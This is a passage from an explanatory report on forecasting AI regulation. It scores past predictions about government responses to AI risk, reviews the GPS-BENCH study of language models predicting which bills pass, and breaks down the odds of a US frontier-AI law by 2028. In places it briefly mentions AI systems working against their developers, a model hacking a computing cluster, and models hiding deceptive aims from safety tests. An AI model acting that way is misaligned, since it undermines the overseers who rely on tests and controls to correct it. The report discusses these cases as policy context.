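Others argue that the breach was an engineering failure and that talk of rogue AI distracts from careless companies. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that industry critics blame many of the year's incidents on poor security. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than its agents and said developers could slow down whenever they liked. If they are right, better containment and clear liability would do more good than licences for new models. But carelessness is not an argument against regulation in general. Equipment faults and operators' mistakes caused the accident at Three Mile Island, and new rules on emergency planning followed. Several developers have also reported similar incidents, so the problem is not limited to one badly run company.

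A third objection is that laws written in haste will favor the leading companies, which have lobbyists and ready-made drafts. Anthropic's bill is an example of how this could happen. It would apply only to companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Exempting small companies answers the usual complaint that regulation crushes start-ups.

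But the bill would also override some state laws on audits and incident reports, and it would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has done damage on that scale. The large developers might therefore gain more from replacing state laws with a milder federal one than from burdening their smaller rivals.

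## Forecasts of AI governance and how they have fared

Well before 2026, a few people wrote predictions of how governments and the public would respond as AI improved. Some expected hardly any response, while others expected a lot of regulation. Enough has happened since to score some of their predictions.

### Would anyone sound the alarm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of what people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about its dangers since the 2000s, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people would never agree in time that they needed to act. He thought no event before AGI's arrival would persuade everyone that it was close.

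Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argued that progress in AI is like the smoke without the alarm, because experts can always dispute what a new result means.

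This claim has held up so far, though nobody can fully judge it until AGI exists, since a clear alarm might still come. The breach at Hugging Face alarmed many people in 2026, but American voters still ranked many other issues above AI.

Two of his side predictions are easier to check, and both look mostly wrong. He expected any general panic to come by coincidence, "set off by a Hollywood movie". Concern instead rose after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and again after Mythos and the breach. He also expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep dismissing the danger of extinction until the end. Several signed a public warning about it in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in 2026.

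Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure". He wrote that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit password will not suddenly become competent after thieves expose a hundred million of those passwords. Congress fits this rule, since it passed no AI safety law after ChatGPT or the breach. California fits it less well, because it passed a law a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. But the rule is hard to refute, since a pessimist can call any new law incompetent.

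In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett expected nearly the opposite. He criticised what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and predicted that governments would adopt broad safety rules as powerful systems spread, and tighten them as AI affected more of people's lives. He worried more about badly written regulation than about a lack of regulation.

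Barnett published the post on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. One commenter conceded that they and much of the AI safety community had misjudged how much regulation would come and how quickly.

The forecast has been more accurate about the amount of regulation than about its direction. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have all passed AI laws since then. But President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules just as AI was becoming more capable. Barnett also claimed that substantial regulation would arrive by default, without a special effort from people worried about AI risk, but this can't be tested because those people kept campaigning for it.

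He attached numbers to one prediction, giving a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He listed several methods that would qualify, such as testing a model in a simulated world or having a second model judge whether the first model's answers are lies.

This forecast is unusually specific, but it is awkward to score because it gives a range of probabilities. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the rules are adopted in time, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 and one of 90% scores 0.01. If they aren't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81. A scorer would also have to decide whether a state law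 counts as adoption "in the United States" and which requirements are sensible.

Barnett's post records an earlier disagreement that events in 2026 helped to settle. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote a story about the coming decades in which AI systems cause a series of alarming incidents, including one where a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster. The public forgets each one as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people would react more strongly, because they understand oil spills but would not understand a new technology that was becoming more powerful every year.

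The Hugging Face breach resembled the hacking incident Hobbhahn described, but people did not forget it in a few days. Twenty weeks later, officials were still meeting companies about the accord that followed it. Schubert was therefore closer to being right about attention. Hobbhahn's scepticism holds up better if judged by whether there was a new federal law, because Congress had not passed one.

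### Two pictures of the next decade

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research. The US government plays a small part at first. In February 2027 officials learn that the leading company's model is almost as good at hacking as the best human hackers. China then steals the model, and the White House tightens security but decides against nationalising the company.

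The main political response comes in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that a newer model is working against its developers' intentions. Foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and the company's leaders. The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee slows development.

Real officials became alarmed about a model's hacking ability in April 2026, about ten months earlier than in the story. They responded with testing agreements and, after the breach, a voluntary accord. That gave outsiders some access to the companies but officials no vote in their decisions. The committee in the story does not form until October 2027, so it is too early to call that part of the forecast wrong.

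In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the story. Those measures mostly covered AI capabilities and investment. The chapters on 2025 contain little about government, so the grade is little evidence for or against the political forecast.

A fair score would also treat each event separately, rather than count the whole story as wrong because one event failed to happen. Yudkowsky warns that each added detail makes a story less likely to be true. If a scenario contained ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, all ten would happen only 11% of the time. However, the story does not include a separate probability for each event.

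Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. They compare AI with electricity and the Internet, which had large effects but took decades to spread because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They expect society to manage most of the dangers by ordinary means, such as existing regulators and better computer security. They oppose drastic measures to keep powerful AI in a few hands and prefer making society more resilient.

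Much of this is advice, which events can't prove right or wrong. But it does suggest testing whether governments handle AI through existing institutions or treat it as an emergency. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. State attorneys general investigated the breach under existing laws, but the federal government restricted foreign access to two models and created the Super Intelligence Force. Even the restriction has a precedent in the old export controls on encryption, so a supporter of the "normal technology" view could cite both it and the state investigations as evidence.

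### Few published probabilities

Ideally, a forecaster would have a long list of probabilities for particular laws, made in advance by many people and later resolved. The two essays and two scenarios don't contain one. Large forecasting panels have mostly predicted when AI will reach certain capabilities, and dated forecasts for AI laws, treaties and agencies appear to be much scarcer. Barnett wrote a question for the prediction market Manifold about his deception forecast, but the question can stay open for years.

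A base rate is a possible substitute. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, checked their data against official records of nearly 83,000 federal bills from the six Congresses since 2015. They identified 558 bills as related to AI, and 14 of those (2.5%) became law.

A forecaster who knew nothing else about an AI bill could therefore start by giving it about a one-in-forty chance of success. The idea behind the bill probably has a better chance, because Congress often copies a proposal into a larger law, such as the annual defence act, and the original bill still counts as a failure. A bill with powerful sponsors in both parties also has a better chance. Le and colleagues made their count before the last of the six Congresses had finished.

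### Can a language model predict which laws pass?

*GPS-BENCH*, published in September 2026, uses 1,233 laws, bills, orders and other policy documents to test language models that simulate policy. For each document, the researchers assemble a dated record of the text, the events that led to it and the companies, agencies and other groups involved. They remove words that give away the outcome, then ask a model whether the measure will pass, who it will affect, and whether each of them will gain or lose. Any examples a model learns from are measures dated before 2024, and the tests use later ones.

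The main score for predicting passage is balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on measures that passed and its accuracy on measures that failed. If 95 of 100 bills fail, a forecaster who always predicts failure is right 95% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| What the forecast uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The jurisdiction alone | 86% |
| The bill | 80% |
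| The bill and the events before it | 89% |
| The bill and a simulation of the actors | 96%, but contaminated |

The method in the first row relies on where a measure came from and uses no language model. Knowing the origin was more useful than reading the measure, probably because most federal AI bills in America fail, while collections of foreign policies consist largely of measures that governments adopted. On 329 American bills, where the country could not help predict the outcome, three models that saw only the titles scored between 51% and 55%, which is close to guessing.

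Adding earlier events raised the score by nine points, as one would expect if the timing of a shock matters. But the resulting score is only three points above the baseline, and the models may have been trained on some of the answers.

Le and colleagues tested for contamination by asking models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later. GPT-3.5, whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021, recovered four of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered all six. A small Qwen model recovered only one but reproduced many later events in another test. They therefore label the 96% result contaminated, since the model may have recalled outcomes from its training data instead of forecasting them.

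Using only bills introduced after a model's training ended would solve this problem, but it skews the sample toward bills that passed. Passage is known immediately, while a bill officially fails only when the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. For a model with knowledge up to the end of January 2025, the researchers found 87 later bills. Only 19 had both a known result and a usable record of earlier events, and 18 of those had passed. Predicting passage every time would therefore have been about 95% accurate.

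Here censoring makes governments look more willing to act than they are, because the bills that will fail are still pending. The researchers have kept 68 dated predictions to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. That test will be much cleaner but may not be very informative. If these are ordinary federal bills and 2.5% pass, only one or two of the 68 will become law, and half of the balanced accuracy will depend on them.

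### Forty-eight decisions in hindsight

An earlier version of the system estimated the chance of adoption for 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025 by having language models play politicians, companies, voters and other groups, each with its own incentives. The descriptions left out names. The system predicted 37 of the 48 outcomes correctly, with a Brier score of 0.11. The reported percentages imply that it was right on 18 of 19 clear cases and 19 of 29 hard ones.

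The table shows some of the forecasts. The second column gives the case that each description seems to match.

| Description | Likely case | Forecast | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-testing and liability bill in a state with many AI companies | California's SB 1047 | 35% | Failed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Congress, 2025 | 27% | Failed |
| First state law against AI discrimination | Colorado | 35% | Adopted |
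| Executive directive under existing authority | Biden's order | 82% | Adopted |
| Comprehensive law that sorts AI by risk | EU AI Act | 82% | Adopted |
| Comprehensive law, but the government falls | Canada | 28% | Failed |
| Law promoting AI, without penalties | Japan | 7% | Partial |

The system produced these figures after the events, so they are not a forecaster's track record. A famous case is recognizable even without its name, and the description of the Canadian case may have given away much of the answer if it mentioned the government's fall. The EU's act also seems to appear twice among the 48, once as a whole and once for its rules on general-purpose models.

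The scoring rules also affect the result. The researchers counted partial and pending outcomes as one half, and called a forecast of such an outcome correct if it fell between 25% and 75%. So a forecast of 50% for a bill that was still pending earned a perfect score. Japan's law passed, but they recorded the outcome as partial, apparently because the law was so light. This reduced the squared error for that forecast from 0.86 to 0.18.

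The system gave Colorado's law a 35% chance of being enacted, and the state enacted it, so the forecast counts as wrong. But Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so the same forecast would have counted as right if the question had been whether the law would ever apply to anyone.

To check whether the system was relying on memory, Le and colleagues invented eight cases in fictional places, and it predicted all eight correctly. They also reversed the main incentive in five real cases, and each time the forecast changed as they expected. These results make it less likely that the system was only recalling outcomes. But the researchers decided the right answers using the theory built into the system, so the tests can't show that real legislatures follow that theory. They also describe the 48-case test as superseded.

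### A simulated shock and a real one

The same early system also made a forecast about warning shots, estimating the chance that a government would adopt two measures in 2028: a licence requirement for training the most powerful models and a milder requirement to report large training runs.

| Situation | Licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor issue | 8% | 18% |
| After an attack on the power grid | 82% | 82% |
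| High unemployment blamed on AI | 72% | 72% |
| Shrinking economy, with AI as a source of growth | 8% | 72% |
| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

On these figures, a single incident makes a licence about ten times as likely. But the American response to the breach at Hugging Face included neither a federal licence nor a binding federal duty to report training runs.

This does not refute the forecast. An attack that cut off people's electricity would affect far more voters than a breach at one AI company, and the system gave no deadline for adoption. The breach also came shortly before an election, a situation in which the system gave a licence only an 18% chance. The researchers say the order of the figures matters more than their values. Even so, an 82% chance of a licence implies that one event can remove nearly every obstacle to a law, and the veto, the filibuster and the disputes over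 state law all remained after the summer of 2026.

According to the same paper, strict controls on advanced AI "stay hard" to adopt even after a simulated cyber incident, while consumer protections remain feasible. This fits 2026 better but is hard to reconcile with the 82% forecast. If the system gets credit for predicting the weak response, the 82% forecast should also count against it.

### Exercises with human players

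In tabletop exercises, people rather than language models play officials or executives, receive news of a crisis, and decide what to do. The best-known series on AI is probably Intelligence Rising, in which teams act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years of rapid progress. In a 2024 report on 43 games, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues observed that races between teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

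The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*. The players' decisions helped shape the story, so any agreement between the exercises and the story is not independent support for either.

These exercises can reveal options that a lone forecaster would miss and show how hard it is to agree under pressure. They are poor evidence of how often governments would make a given choice. The organisers decide how fast AI improves, what news arrives and which moves are possible. Players also have no voters to face, and a law that takes a legislature two years to pass may take one turn of the game.

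Language models playing the same kinds of roles have a different weakness in that they seldom change position. In one run of *GPS-BENCH*, ten simulated actors argued over the American chip export controls of 2022, and none of their 270 attempts to persuade each other changed an actor's position. In another run, thirteen actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told the actors to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

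The White House, by contrast, changed its position on testing within weeks of the Mythos announcement. A simulation in which positions hardly move may predict reasonably well in ordinary years but badly after a sudden capability gain. The researchers also found little benefit from the role-playing, as a single model that considered all the actors together was better at predicting who would gain or lose from a measure than separate agents that each represented one actor.

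### Predictions for the next Congress

The Congress that opens in January 2027 will test several current forecasts. National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to begin early in the year. It calls a federal law overriding state AI laws "far less likely" than before, and gives bills on children's online safety and chip export controls the best chance of passing. It also expects bills on advanced AI safety to gain "real momentum", but warns of gridlock.

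None of these predictions includes a probability, and the last two are compatible with almost any result, because a safety bill's passage can be attributed to momentum and its failure to gridlock. The table restates the predictions as questions with definite answers. Other wordings and deadlines are possible. The final deadline is the end of that Congress.

| Question | Deadline | Answer the forecast implies |
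|---|---|---|
| Does a congressional committee question an executive of a leading AI developer at a public hearing on safety? | 30 June 2027 | Yes |
| Does a full committee approve a bill that requires audits or incident reports from developers of advanced AI? | 31 December 2027 | Probably yes |
| Does a law on children's online safety or chip exports pass before one on advanced AI safety? | 3 January 2029 | Yes |
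| Does Congress override state laws on AI safety? | 3 January 2029 | No |
| Does a federal law impose binding safety duties on developers of advanced AI in general? | 3 January 2029 | Probably no, without a major incident |

A natural candidate for the second question is Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. A separate draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable when their AI does something that would be illegal for a person. That draft could become law without settling the last question, because it would impose liability after harm rather than a duty to prevent it.

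The outgoing Congress may also complicate the chip question by adding chip restrictions to its defence bill. If it does, the forecast that such controls can pass will look right but will be less informative about the new Congress, which may have no reason to pass another such law.

The exception for "a major AI incident" is the largest loophole. If a broad law passes, someone who predicted that none would pass without such an incident can call whatever happened beforehand major. The condition could instead specify an incident that kills at least ten people or causes $1 billion in damage. The breach at Hugging Face would then not count, and the forecast would be wrong if Congress passed a broad law in 2027 without an incident that met this threshold.

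The base rate gives a rough starting point for the last question. Seven proposals stood out in early December 2026. If the sponsors reintroduced all seven and each had an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be about 16%. But the proposals are not independent, since the same veto could stop them all, and passing one might make the rest unnecessary. They have also received far more attention than the average AI bill, and not all of them would impose general safety duties. A forecaster should therefore adjust the 16%, and say by how much and why before the new Congress meets.

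## Why forecasters disagree

Based on the record of past bills, the chance that at least one of the seven leading federal proposals passes is about 16%, but informed forecasters could adjust that figure far up or down. They disagree partly about what the question means and partly about how legislatures, companies and frightened people behave. Researchers could start collecting evidence on much of that behavior now.

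### Any response, a binding rule or an adequate one

Twenty weeks after the breach at Hugging Face, there had been some government response but no new federal law, and nobody could yet tell whether protection was adequate. Whether a forecaster was right therefore depended on which of these outcomes they had predicted.

Barnett's forecast shows how people can seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett says he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, which policies governments would still fail to adopt. Habryka named any testing system "robust to deceptive alignment", meaning one that a model could not pass by hiding its aims. Barnett's 60–90% forecast is about whether rules will include sensible precautions against deception, and he does not claim they would always work. If a law in 2034 required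 lie-detector tests that a clever model could pass while hiding its aims, both men could say they had been right.

Forecasters have good reason to predict whether binding rules will be adopted without judging whether they will be adequate, because anyone can check whether a law exists, and a weak law can be strengthened later. Barnett expects regulators to strengthen rules as evidence of deception builds up. But he also cites a binding law that may have done harm, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on films and software, even for people who did not infringe copyright, and some people argue that it discouraged research on computer security.

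People who agree that a law is needed can still disagree about which law would be adequate. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the House draft of June 2026 the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but said Congress should not pass it as written. Bill Gates wants mandatory monitoring instead of kill switches (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

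Forecasters can remove the confusion by giving separate probabilities for a response, a binding rule and an adequate rule. They would also need to agree in advance on how to judge adequacy. For example, researchers could train hidden aims into 20 models and count how many the legally required tests detect. Detecting only two would support Habryka's doubts, while detecting 18 would support Barnett's optimism.

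### Which past cases count

Forecasters who agree on the event may still choose different reference classes, the sets of past cases they use to estimate a base rate. One forecaster might compare an AI law with treaties and technical regulations, which often took many years. Another might compare it with the American drug laws and data-breach laws, which followed within months of an alarming event.

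Suppose that the chance of a binding rule is the same in every year until one exists. If the median lag is m years, the chance of a rule within t years is

1 − (1/2)^(t/m)

| Years from now | Median lag of ten years | Median lag of two years | Equal weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 13% | 50% | 31% |
| 5 | 29% | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% | 73% |

The choice of reference class alone moves the two-year forecast from 13% to 50%. A forecaster who can't decide between the two classes should average the probabilities, which gives about 31%. Averaging the median lags instead gives a lag of six years and a two-year probability of 21%, which is lower because this method assumes the case is of medium speed when it may well be fast.

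The weights should also change as time passes. The chance of two years passing without a rule is 87% in the slow class and 50% in the fast one. If that happens, the weight on the fast class drops from one half to 36%, and the forecast chance of a rule in the following two years is 26%, down from 31% for the first two.

Rules on advanced AI are technical and affect a rich industry, which supports putting them in the slow class, but supporters of the fast class can point to the drafts and the testing body that already exist. Historical cases can't settle this, because a determined forecaster can find a resemblance between AI and almost any of them. Forecasters would do better to write down, before the next shock, which features should make a response fast and which governments have them. If governments with a draft and a regulator then act no sooner than the others, the drug laws were a poor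 guide.

### Does faster AI speed up institutions?

The pacing problem rests on the assumption that lawmaking takes a roughly fixed number of years, so laws fall further behind when jumps in AI capability come closer together.

The alternative is that institutions respond to each visible jump. Suppose every jump gives a legislature a 10% chance of passing a law. After seven jumps, it will more likely than not have passed one. Seven jumps take seven years at one a year, but only 21 months at four a year. Faster AI progress therefore brings the law sooner, but doesn't reduce the number of jumps that happen before it passes.

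Real lawmaking probably mixes the two. Alarm can make politicians draft faster, but it doesn't add days to the legislative calendar. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page House draft on 4 June, about two months after the Mythos announcement, although work on a draft that long probably began before the announcement. They revised the safety provisions in seven weeks and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September. Eleven other bills carrying most of the package had cleared a committee in July, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

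Institutions also can't respond to a jump that nobody outside the company sees. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that improved itself within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Barnett considers this very unlikely now. He expects capabilities to grow noticeably over years, which would give people time to study failures. His argument is strong as long as companies release their best models, but it would weaken if they kept them for internal use, like the unreleased model involved in the breach.

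Researchers could test which view is right by timing each stage of lawmaking after successive capability jumps. If binding rules take fewer months to arrive as jumps come closer together, institutions are responsive. If only statements, drafts and voluntary agreements arrive sooner, the fixed-time view is right about binding rules, which matter most.

### Do warnings add up or wear off?

Each alarming event may make the next response easier, for example by leaving behind a draft bill, a group of informed legislators or a changed mind. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, opposed the June draft of the FRONTIER Act but later endorsed the bill in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The sponsors had narrowed the bill's limits on state laws in the meantime, so that revision may explain the group's change of position as well as the breach does.

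People can also get used to warnings. In September some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Two weeks later, as AI executives met the president, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "steady hands" but offered no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

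The two views can imply the same chance of a law after the first warning but very different chances after several, so the response to the first warning doesn't show which view is right. Suppose the first warning has a 5% chance of producing a law. If warnings add up, and the chance rises by five percentage points each time, the probability that five warnings produce a law is 56%. If they wear off, and the chance falls by one percentage point each time, the probability is 14%.

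False alarms make forecasting harder still, because a run of them could keep people alert to the risks of AI or teach them to ignore the subject. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Giella reports that the outages added to worries about AI, although officials said they had found no cyberattack.

For a fair comparison, researchers would need incidents of similar severity. They could count the new co-sponsors that AI safety bills gain in the two months after each incident, and check whether those legislators still support the bills when they come to a vote. If the gains grew from one incident to the next, that would favour the view that the effects of warnings accumulate, provided the bills had not become weaker to attract support.

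### Does rivalry block rules?

A company that accepts a costly safety rule may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind a rival. This argument has influenced American policy. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump presented his order against state AI laws as a way to keep pace with China.

But a law that binds every company removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Large companies also want one national standard to replace a growing number of state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). As more states pass laws, these companies have more to gain from a federal one.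 But a deal also becomes harder to reach, because more states have laws to defend and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

A good test of companies' motives is whether the leading developers still support audits in a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force. If they withdraw their support, they mainly wanted relief from state laws. Rivalry with China would look like a weaker obstacle if Congress imposed a duty that could delay American models, and did so before China imposed a comparable one. The rivalry would look like a stronger obstacle if members of Congress who favour such a duty kept voting to wait for China.

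### AI as drafter and lobbyist

AI could also change how fast governments act. Officials can use it to compare bills, summarise evidence or draft regulations, and an agency short of engineers might use it to test other models. Lobbyists can use the same tools to write amendments and thousands of different objections, which could slow rulemaking because American agencies have to respond to significant comments before they issue a rule.

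Faster drafting with AI can speed up lawmaking only so much, because drafting is rarely the slowest step. If a law takes 24 months and drafting takes two of them, drafting ten times as fast saves less than two months. Delaying a law is also easier than passing one, since opponents need to win at only one stage. But if AI helped legislators find a compromise sooner, it would speed up a slower part of the process. If agencies that use AI heavily start to finish rules faster than similar agencies that don't, after adjusting for the number of comments they receive, that would be evidence that AI speeds up rulemaking.

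### Sleepwalking and waiting for someone else

Many disagreements about AI policy stem from different expectations of how strongly people will respond to danger. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution, and predictions that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

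He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse a prediction, which is what they would bet on, with a warning, which is what they expect if nobody acts. A warning read as a prediction will seem too pessimistic.

The opposite error is to assume that someone will act. A commenter on Schubert's essay mentions the summer of 1914, when diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war, and the financial crisis of 2008, when traders could take risks because they trusted the authorities to keep the system safe. If everyone assumes this, nobody has a reason to act, much like the students who sat in the smoke because the others did.

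Schubert replied that to show this error, one has to show that people had predicted a disaster would be prevented, as well as that nobody prevented it. His own examples need the same care, since a predicted disaster may not have happened because people worked to stop it or because it was never going to happen. A fair test would take a representative sample of old warnings and record what people at the time expected others to do. Another commenter proposed something similar and noted how hard it would be.

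Schubert lists five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely: the danger arrives too fast, people can't easily see it, voters care more about other things, conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation, and the problem is technically harder than it first seemed. He suspects forecasters adjust too little for these conditions, and so expect too much sleepwalking in most cases and too little in a few.

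AI could plausibly meet all five conditions, so the year 2000 computer bug, which had a known deadline and a well-understood cause, is not a good reason for reassurance. But some AI risks may meet fewer of the conditions than others. Hacking is easier to see than a model's hidden aims, so a forecaster can reasonably expect a quick response to hacking and a slow one to deception.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

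A forecast of inaction may prompt action. If a respected panel announced a 90% chance that Congress would pass no AI law, voters might complain, donors might pay for a campaign, and a senator might see a chance to lead. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares forecasters in this position to people shooting at "a target that moves whenever they fire".

For example, suppose the true chance of inaction is 80% minus half of whatever probability the panel publishes. If the panel publishes 80%, the chance drops to 40%. If it publishes 20%, people relax and the chance is 70%. Only a forecast of about 53% matches the chance that results from publishing it. If Congress instead acted whenever the published chance of inaction was above 50% and did nothing otherwise, no forecast would match.

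Schubert argues that predicting disaster outright can move people more than warning that it will happen "if nobody acts", because people know that someone will act. This gives campaigners a reason to sound more certain than they are. It also makes their forecasts hard to score, since a prediction that prompted a law will look wrong if the law prevents the disaster.

An optimistic forecast can also reduce the chance that it comes true. Barnett thought substantial regulation would come by default, so he advised people worried about AI to spend less effort on making regulation happen and more on making it good. If that default depended on pressure from campaigners, and they followed his advice, less regulation would come.

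A pessimistic forecast can instead come true because people believe it. In the colour game described earlier, live information about how few players had switched discouraged others from switching. Likewise, a senator who hears that an AI bill has no chance of passing may work on something else that year.

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these problems. A panel could publish one probability that a law will pass if a committee approves a bill by the end of 2027, and another if no committee does. Readers can then influence whether a committee approves a bill without making the forecast wrong. Researchers could measure the effect of forecasts by showing them to randomly chosen legislative staff and not to others, then comparing how much work the two groups' offices do on AI.

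### A federal law by the end of 2028

Breaking a question into steps helps show where two forecasters disagree. One example is whether the United States will enact a binding law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, by 31 December 2028. To count, a law must require the developers of these models to take safety measures and must penalise those that don't, but it need not have taken effect by the deadline. Executive orders, chip export controls and laws that only impose liability after harm don't count.

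The June draft would have qualified. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it required audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audits would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, so forecasting a permanent law would require a different question.

The figures below are illustrative and represent a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable optimist. They start with the new Congress in January 2027, and the figure for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column shows how far the sceptic's total would rise if the sceptic accepted the optimist's figure for that step alone.

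| Step | Sceptic | Optimist | Sceptic's total with this step changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The House passes a qualifying bill | 60% | 90% | 5% |
| The Senate passes one too | 30% | 65% | 7% |
| Both pass the same text | 70% | 85% | 4% |
| The bill becomes law | 25% | 80% | 10% |
| All four steps | 3% | 40% | – |

House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes, but a sceptic would doubt that they can agree on one, since they are divided over licensing and over who should write it. In the Senate, Democrats need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their Senate leader, and his office has promised comprehensive legislation.

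A sceptic would reply that Schumer's last attempt produced a report recommending at least $32 billion in AI spending over three years, but no safety law. In September the Senate also blocked a Republican's bill to require a shutdown mechanism. The Senate can be slow, too. A cryptocurrency bill passed the House by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, but 14 months later the Senate had still not held a final vote, according to Frances (2026), in *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder*.

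Disagreement over state laws could make the bill's text difficult to settle. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. Protecting state laws may therefore win Democratic votes in the House but lose the Republican votes that a bill needs in the Senate.

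Forecasters disagree most about whether Trump would veto the law. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, and he has repeatedly argued that AI needs little regulation. An optimist would answer that he has already asked companies to accept auditors, and that Giella considers AI one of the few subjects on which Trump might have to reconsider. Congress could also attach the law to the annual defence bill, which would make a veto politically harder, though Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

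The sceptic may be counting the president's opposition twice, however. Republican senators are less likely to support a bill that the president opposes, which is one reason for the 30% in the second step. If enough of them support it, the president has probably signalled that he could accept it. Raising the sceptic's last figure from 25% to 60% would bring the total to about 8%.

Another major incident could change the odds at several steps at once. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of one in time to affect Congress, and would use the optimist's figures if it happened and the sceptic's if it didn't. The forecast is then 14%. Averaging the figures for each step and then multiplying the averages gives only 9%, because this treats the steps as independent, when the same incident would push the House, the Senate and the president in the same direction.

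The first formal White House statement on a qualifying bill would be especially informative, because it would help forecasters judge both the chance of a veto and how Senate Republicans would vote. Another hearing, or even a large House majority, would do much less to narrow the gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts.
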